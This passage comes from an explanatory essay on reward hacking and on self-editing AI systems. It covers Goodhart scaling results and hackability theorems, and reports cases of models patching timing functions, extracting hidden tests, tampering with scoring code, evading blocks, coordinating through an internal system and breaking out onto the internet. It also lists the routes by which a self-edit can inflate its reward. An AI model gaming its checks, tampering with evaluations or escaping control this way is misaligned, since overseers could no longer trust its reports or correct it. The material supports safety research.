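Using simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues derived from their formula that retraining the proxy k times during a long run should raise the final gold reward by βd log k, while the part of the curve governed by α stays the same. They did not run the experiment. If the result holds, updating a test during a long run would reduce the extremal problem but not the regressional one.

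Later work has confirmed the general shape more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits training methods with no separate reward model, though a simple quadratic in d fits about equally well. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that performance still rose and then fell as n grew under ordinary best-of-n sampling. Subtracting a penalty from the scores of answers unlike the reward model's usual inputs kept performance improving as n grew. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that drawing more candidate actions increasingly favours those with over-optimistic scores. Choosing actions at random with a bias towards high scores, instead of always taking the top one, helped only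 modestly.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways the true reward can change as optimisation gets stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The early trend therefore doesn't show whether more optimisation would raise or lower the true reward.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far one can optimise with a given amount of data. They repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further improvement required far more data than the last. According to their theory, this is because the achievable gain is limited both by how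 far the model may move from its starting point and by how much the comparisons reveal about which answers are good. Once the model reaches the second limit, the comparisons provide no more information to guide optimisation. This explains why the gold reward stops rising, but not why it can then fall. A similar limit presumably applies to self-edits, with graded test answers in place of comparisons, although Aouad and colleagues didn't study that case.

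### Heavy-tailed errors

We can also judge whether selection helps by comparing how often very large errors and very large true gains occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Financial returns are a common example, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

Suppose again that true gains are normal with a standard deviation of 3 points. About one edit in 3.5 million will then have a true gain of 15 points or more. If measurement errors are usually small but one edit in 10,000 has an error of 15 points or more, almost every measured gain of 15 points will be due to error. The true gain from such an edit will be roughly that of an average edit.

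*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two results for a score whose error is independent of the true value. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a sufficiently lighter one, then as the required score rises, the expected true value of whatever passes returns to the population average, and selection no longer helps. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a compatible result for power laws, a common type of heavy-tailed distribution. When the error has a thicker tail than the goal, the score and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores.

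When developers train a chatbot with a reward model, they usually penalise it for moving too far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues' main result is that this penalty doesn't always stop the reward from rising without any gain in true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, some models have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence, but no more true value than the original. They behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an output with an enormous reward. If outputs with a reward above t have probability c/t, they add about c to the average reward however large t is, while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero as t grows.

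This theorem doesn't require the error and the true value to be independent, but it only shows that such models exist. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a fixed penalty would more likely produce other models. Their reassuring theorem for light tails requires independence, and they say real reward models seem to violate it.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and 16,000 strings written by a chatbot with one of them. The distributions looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous case. A search for strings with unusually high rewards found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way, but it covered only a tiny part of all possible text, so it can't exclude rare exceptions.

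Gao and colleagues found that true value fell even though reward models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this happened because the error depends on true value. In their example, true value follows a standard normal distribution. When it lies between −1 and 1, the score has a normal error with a variance of 4, and outside that range the score is exact. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true value. Yet as the required score rises, the expected true value of the items that reach it tends to zero, because a very high score is more likely to come from a mediocre item with a large error than from an excellent item measured exactly. An unbiased test of self-edits could therefore still reward the wrong edits if it were noisiest for the mediocre ones.

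Test scores for self-edits usually run from 0 to 100%, so they can't have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues mention bounded rewards as a way to prevent catastrophic Goodhart, and a cap does stop a single edit from earning an unlimited reward. But a hack can still win, because an edit that sets the recorded accuracy to 100% gets the highest possible score, which no honest edit can beat. The result then depends on the probability of drawing such an edit relative to that of drawing an honest one with a similar score. In the three-kinds-of-edit example, all scores are bounded, and selection still reduces the true value.

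### Is any proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, approached the problem without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. They asked whether improvement by one measure could ever mean decline by another. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the same under the proxy. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

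J₁(π) < J₁(π′)  and  J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, π scores higher than π′ on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and a change that raises the proxy never lowers the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is one point for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which have a higher true reward. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never scores one set of clean rooms above another that has a higher true reward.

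This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. For example, one robot might clean the attic with a probability of 10% and do nothing else, while another always cleans just the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives the first robot 0.1 and the second 0, but the true reward gives them 0.1 and 1. Because probabilities can be arbitrarily small, a tiny gain on something the proxy includes can always be combined with a large loss on something it leaves out.

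Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a proxy reward is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. With any other proxy, some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't remove the problem. The proof covers environments with a finite number of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action.

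A hackable proxy can still be useful for training. Hackable means only that, for at least one pair of policies in the set, switching from one to the other raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. The definition doesn't specify how much true value is lost, or whether an optimiser would ever make that switch. It also covers harmless cases. Skalse and colleagues observe that a robot learning to wash dishes might in principle solve climate change and get a poor dishwashing score. That possibility makes the proxy hackable, but missing out on it is not a practical concern. The same researchers write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition of an unhackable proxy too restrictive. It argues that a better definition of reward hacking should distinguish reasonable proxies from unrelated ones and specify how far the true reward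 must fall.

Real searches also cover far fewer policies than the theorem does. An outer loop tests perhaps a few hundred edits per round, all shaped by one model's writing habits. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set containing policies that behave differently, every true reward has at least one non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks the policies somewhat differently. The set can be as small as two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to such a pair, comparing the best policy under a proxy with a reference policy. Deciding whether to accept a self-edit also means comparing two policies, the old version and the new one. The score only has to avoid ranking the new version higher when the old one is better, even if it is wrong about every system the search never produces.

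A small set of possible edits can still be hackable, as the example with three kinds of edit shows. Wahi makes the related point that limiting the size of an edit doesn't limit its effects. One added line in a prompt can change a model's behaviour substantially, while a long addition may do very little. A rule that limited edits to a few lines would still allow the two lines that overwrite a score.

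In practice, a search avoids edits that score well for the wrong reason because it rarely proposes them or stops before it finds one. Both of these conditions can change. In the three-kinds example, drawing 20 edits instead of 4 was enough to lose the whole benefit of selection. A more capable model might also propose hacks more than 2% of the time, and then even a short search would find them.

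## What has reward hacking looked like in reinforcement learning?

The example with three kinds of edit used an assumed rate of hacks, 2% of proposals. In trained systems, the measured rate has ranged from about 1% of attempts to all of them, depending heavily on the task. The hacks have also changed over the years, from loopholes that a learner found by trial and error to ones that a language model plans in writing before using them.

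### Two early cases

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game, by reinforcement learning. The researchers wanted the boat to finish the race quickly, but they used the game's points as the reward, and the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. They assumed that a high score would go with a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it circled there, hitting each one as it came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it still scored about 20% more on average than human players.

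Judged by score alone, the agent would have seemed an excellent racer, but anyone who watched the boat could see the problem. The game worked as designed. DeepMind (2020) attributes the behaviour to the points awarded along the way, which made circling the best strategy instead of finishing the race. A more capable learner would therefore have circled too.

The second case comes from digital evolution, where researchers breed programs or simulated organisms by selection. This resembles how an outer loop picks changes to a harness, since both generate variants, score them and keep the best, though it is not reinforcement learning. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects anecdotes from the field, including several about GenProg, which evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output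 matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs had perfect scores, but manual inspection showed that they were still broken. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing to compare against, the scoring code gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

In another experiment, GenProg had to repair a sorting program, and the tests checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which counts as being in order. Random variation was enough to produce both this exploit, which left the tests intact, and the file deletion, which was evaluation tampering.

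In another anecdote, simulated organisms evolved to recognise a test. Charles Ofria wanted to stop his organisms from evolving faster replication so he could study how they coped with mutations. His system tested each mutant in a separate environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat for a while and then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test always used the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they encountered them. He then varied the inputs, but the organisms evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their replication only some of the time, so some passed the test by luck. He finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that was about to outpace its ancestors.

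Lehman and colleagues picked the most striking of 90 submissions, so the anecdotes show what selection can produce but not how often it does.

### Language models that exploit their scoring code

Developers often train language models to write code by running that code against automatic tests and rewarding the model if the tests pass. Because the model can write and run code, it may also be able to interfere with the code that scores it.

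In 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI models, spent three weeks evaluating OpenAI's o3 before its release. One benchmark asked the model to make programs run faster and timed the results. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, o3 replaced Python's timing functions with its own code, which returned very short times even though the program had done little or no computation. In another task, it took the precomputed reference values from the call stack, a record of the functions in progress through which a program can reach data belonging to the code that called it. METR found reward hacking in about 1–2% of test cases.

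The rate was far higher on some tasks. METR varied the instructions to see whether the hacking would stop, and published the results in June 2025. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces them.

| Instruction | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 80% |
| Stick to approaches the designer probably had in mind | 95% |
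| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

None of the instructions METR tried brought the rate of reward hacking below 70%. A one-week project published by BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses, reproduced METR's observation on a smaller scale. When o3 was asked to optimise the training of a model, it hacked the task in all ten runs. It did so just as often when told explicitly that it had to train the model and couldn't copy a reference model. Adding one sentence warning that cheating would lead to disqualification reduced the number to three runs out of ten.

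Such a large drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few runs. If a threat works where a clear rule doesn't, the model probably wasn't confused about the rule. But the project tested only one warning on one task, and it used another language model to label which runs were hacks.

METR wasn't training o3 during its evaluation, so the model earned no reward for these scores. The hacking presumably came from earlier training on tasks with automatic checks. Rogero quotes reasoning that OpenAI's models wrote during reinforcement learning, including the line "We can circumvent verify to always return true." He also cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman in which reinforcement learning was associated with higher rates of hacking, though other differences between the models could partly explain this.

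Not all of these hacks involve the scoring code. In SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark, models fix problems in real software projects. In June 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had an auditor model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the benchmark. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The benchmark's tests can't detect this because they only check whether a fix works.

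Rogero finds the evidence mixed on whether more capable models hack more often. Cursor reported that they generally do, with GPT models as an exception. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark, found the same except for Claude models, while another benchmark, SpecBench, found that more capable models hack less. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement. Thaman found that models that don't hack standard tasks may start to do so on harder versions. A more capable model might therefore appear more honest on a fixed set of tasks only because it can solve more of them.

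### How cheating changes a measurement

METR (2026) encountered the problem on a larger scale in June, when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a full day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

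METR counts it as cheating if a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or by using strategies that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had evaluated with the same harness. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts:

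| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the tasks' reliable range |

How evaluators score cheating can change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its success rate is 40% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 57% if evaluators discard them, and 70% if they count as successes. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's 50% time horizon under the first method but within it under the other two.

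Counting every cheating attempt as a failure is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it couldn't cheat. Counting them all as successes is clearly too generous. Discarding them left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had to approve the published summary, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

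METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misbehaviour was so overt, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

The same ambiguity would affect the measured gain from a self-edit. If an edit made a model much more likely to cheat without changing its ability, an outer loop that counts every passed test as a success could record a large improvement.

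### Loopholes in written rules

A model can also find loopholes without touching any code or looking up any answers. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained language models in 72 simulations of social rules, covering subjects such as drug patents, airline tickets and social media. The model reads the rules and a scoring rubric, then writes a plan. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translates the plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score. The reward for a plan that follows the rules is

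R = η + q

where q ranks the plan's score from 0 to 1 against the other plans in its group, and η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. A plan that breaks a rule gets no reward. After each round, the system adds a new rule to close each loophole that worked, so the model must find another.

In the social media simulation, the rubric awards one point per 1,000 views and deducts 100 points if the platform suspends the account. Views are an easily measured proxy for content that people value. The best score from repeatedly prompting the model without training was 720, and reinforcement learning reached about 25 times that.

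In Liu and colleagues' airline simulation, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving, while the airline can penalise passengers who break its conditions. The trained model recommended hidden-city ticketing, in which a traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. It advised taking only carry-on luggage, because checked bags would go on to the final destination, and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to such bookings. Nine of ten known amendments to the airline's rules were meant to close gaps that this plan exploited.

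Whether this is reward hacking depends on whose aim the reward represents. The plan delivers the cheap and successful trip that the reward measured. It defeats the purpose of the airline's rules, but the reward didn't measure whether the plan respected that purpose. In the social media simulation, by contrast, chasing views can defeat the purpose of the score itself.

To identify loopholes, Liu and colleagues took 32 real regulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and checked whether the model's plans exploited the same gaps. They also used 20 simulations with invented loopholes and another 20 that moved these into fictional worlds. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found with the same number of attempts.

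| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans, no training | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Repeated prompting with updated rules | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolving the prompts | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but sampling many plans from the untrained model found more than half of their loopholes. The model may have read about many of these loopholes, since Liu and colleagues took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. In the fictional worlds, reinforcement learning did worse than sampling. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a reward can draw out loophole-seeking plans nobody asked for than that training is needed to produce them.

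Some evidence suggests that the training taught a general skill. A model trained only on the real regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the invented loopholes than one trained on the invented cases, and the same was true in the fictional worlds. These figures come from the best checkpoint, so they are probably somewhat too high.

Several defences had little effect. Multiplying the penalties in the rubric by 20 meant the model took longer to find its first loophole, but it still found most of the known ones. The best change to the training procedure made the model's choices less random. On three of the real regulations, this lowered the average share of loopholes found from 70% to 57%. The model often refused when asked directly to find loopholes, but hardly ever refused to maximise the score. When asked to review its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

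New rules reduced the reward available from loopholes. Liu and colleagues extended training to 100 rounds in five simulations, and in four of them scores peaked early and then declined. But the model kept finding loopholes, and many later plans reused an earlier trick, reworded to comply with the new rule.

These results all come from simulations in which a language model matched plans to loopholes. Its judgements agreed with human ones on 93 of 100 pairs, so poor matching is unlikely to explain the main results. Liu and colleagues present the study as evidence of a mechanism, not an estimate of real-world damage.

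### What models learn from successful hacks

Successful hacks should become more common as training goes on. Rogero reports signs of this from Alibaba's Qwen team, which trained a coding model both with and without measures to block hacking. When the team blocked certain GitHub actions, the agents tried to get around the block with other commands.

He also describes a much more serious case at OpenAI in 2026. For over two months, models in training exploited an internal software management system, first to pass messages to one another and later to gain administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the models' activity crashed a system in early July. It revoked their access and patched the vulnerabilities, but continued the training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. They soon broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company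 that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

Rogero believes the training had reinforced cooperation in finding exploits. The order of events fits this explanation, but confirming it would require a comparison with similar models trained without the exploits.

Reinforcement learning may also make a model favour the grader over its instructions. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested this by fine-tuning o3 on claims about what users, developers and the grading algorithm preferred, then examining cases where human instructions and the grader conflicted. According to Rogero, the model strongly favoured the grader, and this tendency grew as training progressed.

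Researchers have also asked whether learning to reward hack makes a model misbehave in other ways. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in November 2025, reported "emergent misalignment", where training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to broader misbehaviour. According to Rogero's summary, a model that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 paper by Denison and colleagues that Liu and colleagues cite, had earlier investigated reward tampering in language models.

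Anthropic's researchers first tried the usual remedy, further reinforcement learning from human feedback. This removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks, so a developer who tested the model only by chatting with it would have wrongly concluded that the problem was fixed.

A second remedy, inoculation prompting, worked better. Developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so a model that hacks is following its instructions and isn't rewarded for disobeying them. Researchers don't yet understand well why this works, and later work has found that the protection is incomplete. The Anthropic team recommends it as one defence among several.

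These results may not apply equally to all models. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how hacking emerges. The researchers found it harder than expected to elicit hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect this is because Qwen 3 models tend not to carry the habit from one coding problem to another. In their fine-tuning experiments, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily. If models differ in how readily hacking spreads between coding problems, they probably also differ in how readily it leads to sabotage.

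### From hacking a task to editing a system

Most of these systems exploited a test during a single task and did not choose to change themselves. The developers' reinforcement learning procedure changed their weights. When o3 replaced the timing functions, the effect lasted only while the program ran. If a self-modifying agent put the same code into its harness and the outer loop kept the edit, the false timer would affect every later evaluation that used it.

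The tendency to hack carries over to self-modifying systems because the agent that proposes the edits is built on a language model already trained with reinforcement learning. GenProg needed several generations of random changes before a program deleted the target files, but a language model that already knows how to exploit scoring code could propose such an edit on its first attempt.

Rates of reward hacking are much less transferable. A model that hacks the reward in 80% of its attempts at one task may do so in almost none at another, and a self-editing system may give it fewer opportunities, as SEAL does.

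The risk of emergent misalignment depends on what the outer loop changes. SEAL trains the model's weights on its successful edits, so a rewarded hack could in principle affect the model's behaviour elsewhere. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps the weights fixed, so a hack that survives is a piece of code that someone can find and delete. Inoculation prompting would be of little use there, because it is meant to limit what a model learns from hacking and would leave the hack in the harness.

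The closest of these cases to a self-editing loop is also the least harmful. OpenAI trained a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them more often. OpenAI then used some of their answers to fine-tune new models, which picked up the same habit. Rogero reports that several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins before OpenAI explained the cause in April 2026. The effect was similar to a self-edit, because a quirk in the reward spread through training data from one version to the next, although the models hadn't chosen to train on their own answers. A habit less noticeable than mentioning goblins could have spread through many more versions.

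## In what ways can a self-edit earn reward without improving the system?

The reward for a self-edit, r = S(θ′, τ) − S(θ, τ), depends on the test tasks, the computation the new version spends on them, the old version's score, and the code that calculates and records the results. An edit can raise r through any of these without making the system better. If the edit is kept, it can also influence which edits come next, and so affect later rewards.

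The table lists the main ways a self-edit can earn reward without improving the system. "Observed" means researchers have documented the effect in a working AI system, though the system did not always edit itself and the effect was not always a deliberate hack.

| Route | Access the edit needs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Carry test content | The tasks, their answers or a source that contains them | Observed on single tasks |
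| Fit the test's format or grader | None beyond repeated rewards | Observed for a prompt change |
| Sacrifice untested abilities | None | Observed in SEAL |
| Spend more computation per task | Control over how often or how long the system tries | Observed in harness edits |
| Lower the baseline | A lasting effect on the version that the next edit starts from | Hypothetical for self-edits |
| Change scoring, records or selection | Usually write access to the code or files involved | Observed |
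| Change which edits come later | A lasting effect on the system that proposes edits | Loss of variety observed, steering towards easier rewards hypothetical |

### Gains on an intact test

A self-edit can raise the score by storing answers to the test problems. SEAL's model writes its edit before it sees the questions, so it can only guess at the test content. A coding agent tested on a public benchmark has more opportunity to find the answers, and Cursor's audit found a model looking up known fixes on SWE-bench Pro. If such an agent saved a fix in its own harness, every later version could use it. An agent could do this without intending to cheat, since one that keeps notes on its past attempts may record answers along with lessons. If the notes solve 6 of 100 test problems that the old version failed, the score rises by 6 points, though the new version is no better at unseen problems.

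A self-edit can fit the answer format or the grader without any knowledge of the tasks, given enough rounds of reward for selection to favour whatever the grader scores highly. In one observed case, Wahi's prompt change led a model to use a judge's preferred vocabulary. Part of such a gain can be real. Suppose a grader reads only the last line of each answer, and the old version loses 10 points because it sometimes puts the answer higher up. An edit that fixes the layout regains those 10 points and helps users who need the answer on the last line, but the designers would be wrong to interpret the gain as better reasoning.

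SEAL's forgetting shows that an edit can weaken untested abilities even when the system has no special access. Harness edits could also do this, since a prompt has limited room and instructions for the tested tasks may crowd out others. If the designers value two abilities equally but test only one, an edit that raises the tested ability by 5 points and lowers the other by 8 earns a reward of 5 but lowers the average of the two by 1.5.

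Extra computation is harder to classify. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and it can recognise a correct solution. An edit that allows five attempts raises the success rate to 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%, without making any single attempt more likely to succeed. The Darwin Gödel Machine adopted a similar edit, which generates several solutions and ranks them. The edited system is better if its designers are willing to pay for five attempts. But in this example, giving the old version five attempts too would eliminate the whole gain, so the edit doesn't provide more ability for the same money.

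### Lowering the baseline

The designers measure the gain from an edit against the old version's score. If edits persist and each new version becomes the baseline for the next, an edit that makes the system worse can make later gains easier.

Rewards equal to the change in score don't encourage this. If successive versions score S₀, S₁, …, S_T, the rewards add up to

(S₁ − S₀) + (S₂ − S₁) + … + (S_T − S_{T−1}) = S_T − S₀

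because every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Losing an ability and regaining it therefore earns nothing. But the designers might decide to ignore losses and count only rises, or to pay a flat 1 for every edit that improves on the version before it. The table compares the three rules when the scores run 50, 40, 50, 40, 50.

| Edit | Plain change | Rises only | 1 per improvement |
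|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | +10 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 to 40 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 to 50 | +10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total | 0 | 20 | 2 |

Under either of the altered rules, a system that keeps switching between two versions can earn an unlimited reward without ever scoring above 50.

Random error has a similar effect even if no edit does any harm. Suppose the system's ability never changes, but each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4 points. The difference between successive scores then has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 points. Counting falls as zero, the average rise is 5.7/√(2π), or about 2.3 points per edit. A hundred useless edits would earn about 226 points if only rises count, and about 50 under the flat rule. Under the plain rule, the total is the last error minus the first, which is usually a few points either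 way. Counting only rises would also favour edits that make the system more erratic, because larger swings produce larger rises.

### The bicycle and the shaping theorem

Reinforcement learning researchers met this problem in the 1990s. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. An agent that gets a reward only at a distant goal may take a very long time to find it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress, which is called shaping. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

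Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with an agent moving through a few positions toward a goal. The agent loses 1 point for each step, earns a bonus of 3 for a step in the right direction, and earns 100 for reaching the goal. A step forward and a step back together earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent with unlimited time earns more by going back and forth than by finishing. If the agent also loses an extra 3 points for a step back, the two steps total 2 − 4 = −2, as they would without any bonuses.

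The slides present a theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, which identifies the bonuses that are safe in general. A shaping reward F is potential-based if it has the form

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s and s′ are the states before and after an action, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and γ = 1 means no discounting.

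Ng and colleagues proved that adding such a reward never changes which policies are best. When we add up the discounted shaping rewards along a path, the potentials cancel as before, because each one after the first appears twice with opposite signs. Over an unlimited run with γ below 1 and bounded potentials, the total is −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so the order of the policies can't change. Klassen points out that near-optimal policies therefore stay near-optimal.

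Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy optimal unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

The theorem can be applied to self-edits by treating the final score S_T as the real reward and the current score S_t as the potential, without discounting. The designers then give a reward of S_{t+1} − S_t for each edit and S_T once at the end. If the potential is zero once the run is over, the last shaping reward is −S_T, which cancels the final reward and leaves only the score changes. The policy that earns the most from these score changes is therefore the one that reaches the highest final score. A rule that rewards only rises in score can't be put in this form, because undiscounted potential-based rewards always add up to zero around a loop, while going from 50 to 40 and back earns 10 under that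 rule.

The theorem doesn't correct faults in the final score, so a system can still raise S_T by fitting the grader or tampering with it. The cancellation also depends on using one test throughout. Suppose version A scores 60 in arithmetic and 50 in writing, while version B scores 50 in arithmetic and 60 in writing. If the designers alternate the two tests and measure each gain on the current one, a system can earn 10 points every round by switching to whichever version scores higher on it. Drawing fresh questions at random from one pool adds noise but doesn't create a reliable loop like this.

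The normalised gain, which divides each rise by the largest rise possible, has a different weakness when designers add it up over persistent edits. A rise from 40% to 50% in one edit earns 10/60, or 0.167, while two rises of 5 points each earn 5/60 + 5/55, or 0.174. A system could therefore earn slightly more by splitting one improvement into several small ones. It wouldn't earn more by repeatedly lowering and raising its score, because the fall from 50% to 40% subtracts 0.2, which is more than the rise adds.

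SEAL tests each edit on a copy of the model and then discards the copy. All the edits in a round start from the same weights and the same baseline. An edit that damages its copy earns nothing, and no later edit can earn a reward by repairing the damage. SEAL therefore doesn't create the same incentive as the rule that yields 2 in the table, although its basic form resembles that rule in giving a flat reward of 1 for an improvement.

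SEAL's weights do change between rounds, when the model learns to imitate its successful edits. A model that had become worse at answering unaided would have more to gain from its next edits. But the training gives an edit no credit for rewards in later rounds, so it doesn't reinforce a change for making later gains easier. The incentive to weaken the model first would appear if the designers kept the flat reward, made every edit permanent and trained the model to maximise its total reward over many edits.

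### Changing the judge

Evaluation tampering usually requires write access, and it has already occurred in self-improving systems. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one edit removed markers that the scoring code used to detect false claims.

A system can sometimes distort the records without write access to them. Suppose it solves 50 of 100 tasks, and the scoring code leaves out any task on which the program crashes. If an edit makes the program crash on 30 of the tasks it can't solve, the score rises from 50% to 50 out of 70, or 71%. An edit could cause such crashes by accident, for instance by making the program run out of memory on hard problems.

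Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, asked when an agent has a reason to change the standard by which it judges outcomes. In their model, the agent chooses an action in the world at each step and may also choose its next utility function, which assigns a number from 0 to 1 to each history of actions and observations. They compare several ways the agent might value its future. Two of them are

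hedonistic:  E[ u_{t+1}(h_t) + γu_{t+2}(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_{t+3}(h_{t+2}) + … ]

realistic:  E[ u_t(h_t) + γu_t(h_{t+1}) + γ²u_t(h_{t+2}) + … ]

where h_k is the history up to and including step k, and u_t is the utility function the agent has at step t. The hedonistic agent judges each stage of the future by the utility function it will have after that stage's modification. The realistic agent judges every stage by its current function, and it also predicts how its modified successors would behave.

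If the hedonistic agent changes its utility function to one that always returns 1, its value becomes 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). No plan can have a higher value, since utility never exceeds 1. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and discovers a bug that lets it make this change. A hedonistic agent would use the bug and lose interest in chess. A realistic agent would leave its utility function alone, because it would predict that its successor would have no reason to win, and its current utility function rates that outcome as bad.

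Their main theorem shows that if any realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its original utility function, every later policy it adopts will also choose optimal actions in the situations it actually reaches. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code with the same behaviour. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Bill Hibbard, 2011) had already shown that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only when it expects a strict improvement by its current function. The 2016 theorem drops this requirement, so it also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

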